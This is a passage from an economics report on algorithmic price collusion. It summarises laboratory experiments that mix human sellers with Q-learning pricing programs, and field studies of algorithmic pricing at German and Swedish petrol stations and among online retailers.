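Every seller in the experiments described so far was a program. In real markets, people still set many prices and decide whether a program keeps setting prices. Economists have studied both decisions in laboratory markets where participants earn real money.

*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) compared people, programs and mixtures of the two under the same rules. Two or three sellers each pick a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller if the price is 4 or less, and sellers tied for the lowest price share the customers. Production costs nothing, so the monopoly price is 4, and Werner takes 1 as the competitive price. After each round, the match has a 95% chance of continuing, which represents a discount factor of 0.95. Each participant played three matches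 of 25, 17 and 11 rounds, with new people each time.

The program was a Q-learner that Werner trained against other Q-learners and then froze. He picked it from many simulations because it earned well in all situations and seldom failed to play its best response. It had learned essentially the forgiving rule described earlier, with 4 as the high price and 1 as the punishment price. Participants knew which sellers were programs but not what rule they followed. A passive participant collected the program's profits, so undercutting it cost a real person money.

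The table shows the average market price, which is the price customers paid. For markets with people, the average covers all three matches. For markets with only programs, it covers 1,000 simulations with the same learning settings.

| Sellers using the program | Two-seller market | Three-seller market |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two | 3.97 | 2.48 |
| Three | – | 2.26 |

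In two-seller markets, replacing one person with a program makes no statistically significant difference to the price (p = 0.84), but replacing both raises it almost to the monopoly level. Replacing one of two colluding programs with a person lowers the price from 3.97 to 2.61, nearly halfway to the competitive price.

A program retrained for profit would probably achieve less than that. In this market the best response to the frozen program is to charge 4 forever, which earns 120 per round. The alternative is to undercut at 3, charge 1 in the next round so that the program goes back to cooperating, and then undercut again. This earns 180 and 30 in alternate rounds, an average of 105. Werner estimates that in the last match 61% of people always cooperated, 29% followed the undercutting cycle and 10% always charged the low price. A learning program that explored enough would also learn to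 cooperate, and the price would go back to 4.

With three sellers the same cycle is profitable. Each seller earns 80 when all three charge 4, while a seller using the cycle earns 180 and 20 in alternate rounds, or 100 on average. A well-trained newcomer facing two copies of the program would therefore end the monopoly price. Customers would pay 3 and 1 in alternate rounds, and each incumbent's average profit would fall from 80 to 10. Only about 29% of people found this strategy, and 48% always cooperated. The average price was 2.48, which Werner found was not statistically different from the 2.26 in markets of three programs. But that 2.26 is an average over many separately trained groups, most of which had not learned the forgiving rule. Three copies of the selected program would charge 4, so replacing one copy with a person lowered the price considerably.

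By contrast, markets with one program and two people had a lower price (1.32) than markets with three people (1.86), although the evidence is weak (p = 0.07, with seven independent groups on each side). The program returns to 4 only after all three sellers have charged 1 in the same round, and both people then have to charge 4 with it, which they rarely managed. Normann and Sternberg (2023), whose study Werner discusses, found instead that one program playing tit for tat among three sellers made a simpler market more collusive. A single unusual seller can therefore raise or lower prices, depending on whether the others can work out how to cooperate with it.

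Werner also tested two programs with longer, more complicated punishments against one person. Undercutting them wasn't profitable, and the best response was to match the monopoly price, yet prices were lower in every match than with the forgiving rule. An incumbent that no one can profitably undercut still can't restore a high price if its new partner doesn't understand its strategy.

These results depend on how much practice people have had. The price in markets with three human sellers rose from 1.57 in the first match to 2.40 in the last, about as high as in markets with three programs. So Werner's finding that programs weaken competition in three-seller markets when most of the sellers use them holds only while the human sellers are inexperienced. The design also leaves out two parts of the retraining problem, because the people had no established convention with the program to break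 and the program couldn't learn from them.

### People who may hand over their prices

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* tested the same program in the same two-seller market, but let people decide whether to use it. The 300 participants, 100 in each of three treatments, each played five matches. In the baseline they set their own prices. In the second treatment they could choose at the start of a match to let the program set all their prices, and in the third they could ask it for recommendations and override them. Everyone first practised for 15 periods against the program. Participants who could use it also saw how it had performed in Werner's experiment.

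Between 45% and 86% of participants, depending on the match and the treatment, adopted a program that colludes perfectly with its own copy. Adoption was about 29 percentage points higher when they could override the program, and it fell over the five matches in both treatments. Full delegation raised the average price by 0.64 in the first match, but by the fifth match the program had made the market more competitive. People without a program then charged 3.12, those who could delegate fully charged 2.72, and those who could get recommendations charged 2.22.

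Under full delegation, each seller's choice affected the other's profit. When both delegated, each earned 120 per round. When only one did, the seller using the program earned 57 and the one setting prices by hand earned 95. When neither did, each earned 50. Customers buy 60 units and production costs nothing, so these profits imply average prices of 4, about 2.5 and about 1.7, respectively.

If we treat the person setting prices by hand as the reformed seller, that seller earns 21% less than under full collusion and the incumbent earns 52% less, so both would prefer full collusion. But the comparison is between different pairs of people, who chose how to set prices at the start of each match, and nobody left an existing arrangement partway through.

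In 44 of the 127 markets where only one seller delegated, the other repeatedly undercut the program and then charged 1 to reset it. The program's owner earned 21 per round in these markets, compared with 90 in the other mixed markets. The undercutters also earned less than they could have, as the cycle yields at most 105 per round and steady cooperation yields 120. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* attributes the undercutting to a wish to do better than the opponent, because participants had completed practice rounds and the instructions made the gains from cooperation clear. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko also found that people defect too often against a program they know is playing grim trigger. A learning program that maximises its own profit has no wish to beat its opponent, and a firm may not either, so this undercutting may be rarer in real markets.

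Some owners of undercut programs stopped using them, even though the programs' strategy never changed. The simulations leave out this reaction. Delegation was the better choice on average, whatever the other seller did, but 59% of those who delegated against a person in the first match earned less than the average pair of people. Adoption then fell by about five percentage points per match. A reformed seller may therefore also be able to break a convention by making the incumbent's program so unprofitable that its owner removes it. However, owners in the experiment reconsidered only when they met a new partner, so it doesn't show that they would do so in a long relationship with the same rival.

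When people could override the program, they charged more than it recommended in 32% to 43% of the cases where it recommended a price of 1 after a deviation. They may have been trying to restore the high price, but the program returns to that price only after both sellers have charged 1 in the same round, so charging more prolonged the punishment. Runs of these recommendations lasted 1.9 rounds on average, and 3.1 rounds when only one seller used the program; one lasted 21 rounds. Putting a person in charge of a colluding program thus lowered prices without retraining, although here both sellers had that option and in most markets both had adopted the program.

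The experiment also shows why real market data are hard to interpret. Pairs in which both people turned down full delegation played the same game as the baseline pairs, yet charged lower prices from the first match. One likely reason is that people who turn down a collusive program are less cooperative to begin with. If so, price differences between sellers with and without a program partly reflect differences between the sellers themselves.

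### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known market study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), examined petrol stations in Germany, where self-learning pricing software became widely available in 2017. Germany's Market Transparency Unit for Fuels publishes stations' prices, but there is no public record of which stations bought the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred it from each station's pricing patterns.

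Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four researchers, describe the method in a summary that is also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

1. For each station, they tracked four markers of automated pricing: the number of price changes per day, the speed of response to competitors' price changes, and the responses to changes in the crude oil price and in the local weather.
2. For each marker, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply, called a structural break.
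3. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the four breaks fell within four weeks of each other.

About 20% of stations met this test, most of them with breaks around the summer of 2017, when the software came onto the market.

Stations choose whether to adopt the software, and those that do may have had rising margins anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used an instrument, a variable that affects adoption but should not otherwise affect a station's margin. Their instrument was the share of the brand's stations that had adopted, which they treated as a sign that headquarters supported the software. This reduces the selection problem as long as headquarters didn't support the software for reasons that also raised local margins.

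Clark and Ershov estimate that adopting the software raised margins by about 15% on average. In the published article, only stations with local competitors gained. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, by an estimated 40% or slightly less compared with markets where none did. If two competing stations each earned 10 cents a litre without the software, they would earn roughly 14 cents if both adopted it and still about 10 if only one did. Monopoly stations could benefit from better demand prediction but not from softer competition, so their lack of gains suggests that the software didn't raise margins simply by predicting demand better.

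Mistakes in identifying adopters could make a small effect of a single adopter hard to detect. If some apparent adopters had only changed managers, some markets counted as having one adopter really had none.

In markets where all stations had adopted algorithmic pricing, a station became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately with its own, while its response to price rises didn't change. Clark and Ershov call this "somewhat analogous" to a punishment strategy or to price matching. The price data can't show which of the two it is, or whether a longer undercutting plan would have been profitable, which is the main question in the dispute over simulated punishment.

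### Joining a convention and leaving one

If margins are high only when both stations have the software, as the German result suggests, one station might be able to bring them back down by dropping it. This assumes that margins depend only on which stations have the software now, not on what happened before.

A market where one of two adopters withdraws probably differs from one where only one station ever adopted, because in the latter the two stations never built a convention. After a withdrawal, the remaining program has already learned from a period of high prices, and the manager who takes over pricing at the other station has seen the profits. That manager can keep matching the high price by hand, as most people facing a single program in Werner's last match did, so prices could stay high. They could also fall quickly if the remaining program responds to unfamiliar prices with low ones,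 as the frozen Q-learners did.

The method can't resolve this either. It keeps only the sharpest break for each marker, so a station that adopted the software in 2017 and quit in 2019 would most likely get a single date. Stations also don't quit at random. An owner who drops the software after a bad year will have low margins before and after, for reasons unrelated to the rival.

Clark and Ershov point out that if both stations use the same supplier's software and it pools their data, the supplier may coordinate prices for both, which lawyers call a hub-and-spoke arrangement. A station that left would then remove its data from the hub as well as its program from the market, and the effect could be larger than in any simulation with two separate learners. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of pricing software to find out how common this is.

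### When one firm changes its pricing

None of the field studies described here follows a firm that dropped its pricing program while its rivals kept theirs, so it is unknown how prices would change in that case. A few related cases involve firms that adopted or changed their pricing methods.

The closest evidence is from Sweden. Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, studied Swedish petrol stations from 2021 to 2023 and knew which algorithm each station used and when, so he didn't have to infer adoption. Only a handful used AI. After switching, they changed prices far more often and charged relatively more during the afternoon peak in demand, but their average margins were somewhat lower. So adoption by a few stations didn't bring the gain that German stations saw when whole local markets adopted. With so few stations, though, a local price war or an unusual location could account for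 the difference. The stations were also taking up a new program, and there is no evidence that they had been colluding before.

Friberg also found that simple rule-based programs are widespread in Sweden, where three of the four major chains get theirs from outside suppliers. Where a station had only one competitor within a ten-minute drive, algorithms responded to price cuts faster than people did. This matters for reading the German data, because quick responses to price cuts don't prove that a program has learned to collude. An owner can write a rule to match the cheapest neighbour.

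Speed alone may still raise prices. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found that online retailers with faster pricing technology respond quickly to price changes by slower rivals. In their model, if one firm adopts the better technology, all firms can charge more. The slower firm knows the faster one will react to any price it sets, so it gains less from a price cut. In the standard market, this produces the leader-follower prices worked out earlier, with the slow seller as the leader and both prices above the competitive level.

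Reforming one seller should work here. If the fast seller gave up its speed advantage, both prices would return to the competitive level, because the difference in speed kept them high. The reformed seller would bear most of the loss, with its profit falling by about 24% and its rival's by only 6%. The German result is a reason for caution, since margins there didn't rise when only one of two stations adopted pricing software.

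In Melbourne, one petrol retailer moved its competitors towards higher prices. Petrol prices there run in cycles, and for a time the whole market raised them together on a fixed day. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, the leading retailer replaced this with a new pattern. It raised prices at a handful of stations, waited for competitors to match, and then continued the increase over several days. Smaller retailers had less reason to hold out for a better deal, and the market still follows the new pattern. The leader could test each step cheaply because it had many stations, and its rivals also gained by following. A similar firm trying to lead a market down from collusive prices could also test each step cheaply, but its rivals would not gain by following. Nothing in the account links the change to pricing software.

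For a useful field test of a one-firm reform, researchers would need a firm that changed its pricing program on a known date, for reasons unrelated to its own market. For example, a software supplier that served only one of two neighbouring petrol stations might have an outage, or a chain might switch suppliers nationwide. A short outage would resemble a forced deviation, while a permanent switch would be closer to a reform. Researchers could then compare prices at the rival station with prices at similar stations that the change didn't affect.

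Authorities could also run the programs themselves. Clark and Ershov suggest testing pricing algorithms on simulated scenarios before firms use them, and flagging those that respond to price cuts in ways that keep prices high. An authority with copies of both sellers' programs could also retrain one against the other, while the other keeps learning, before deciding whether to order a reform.
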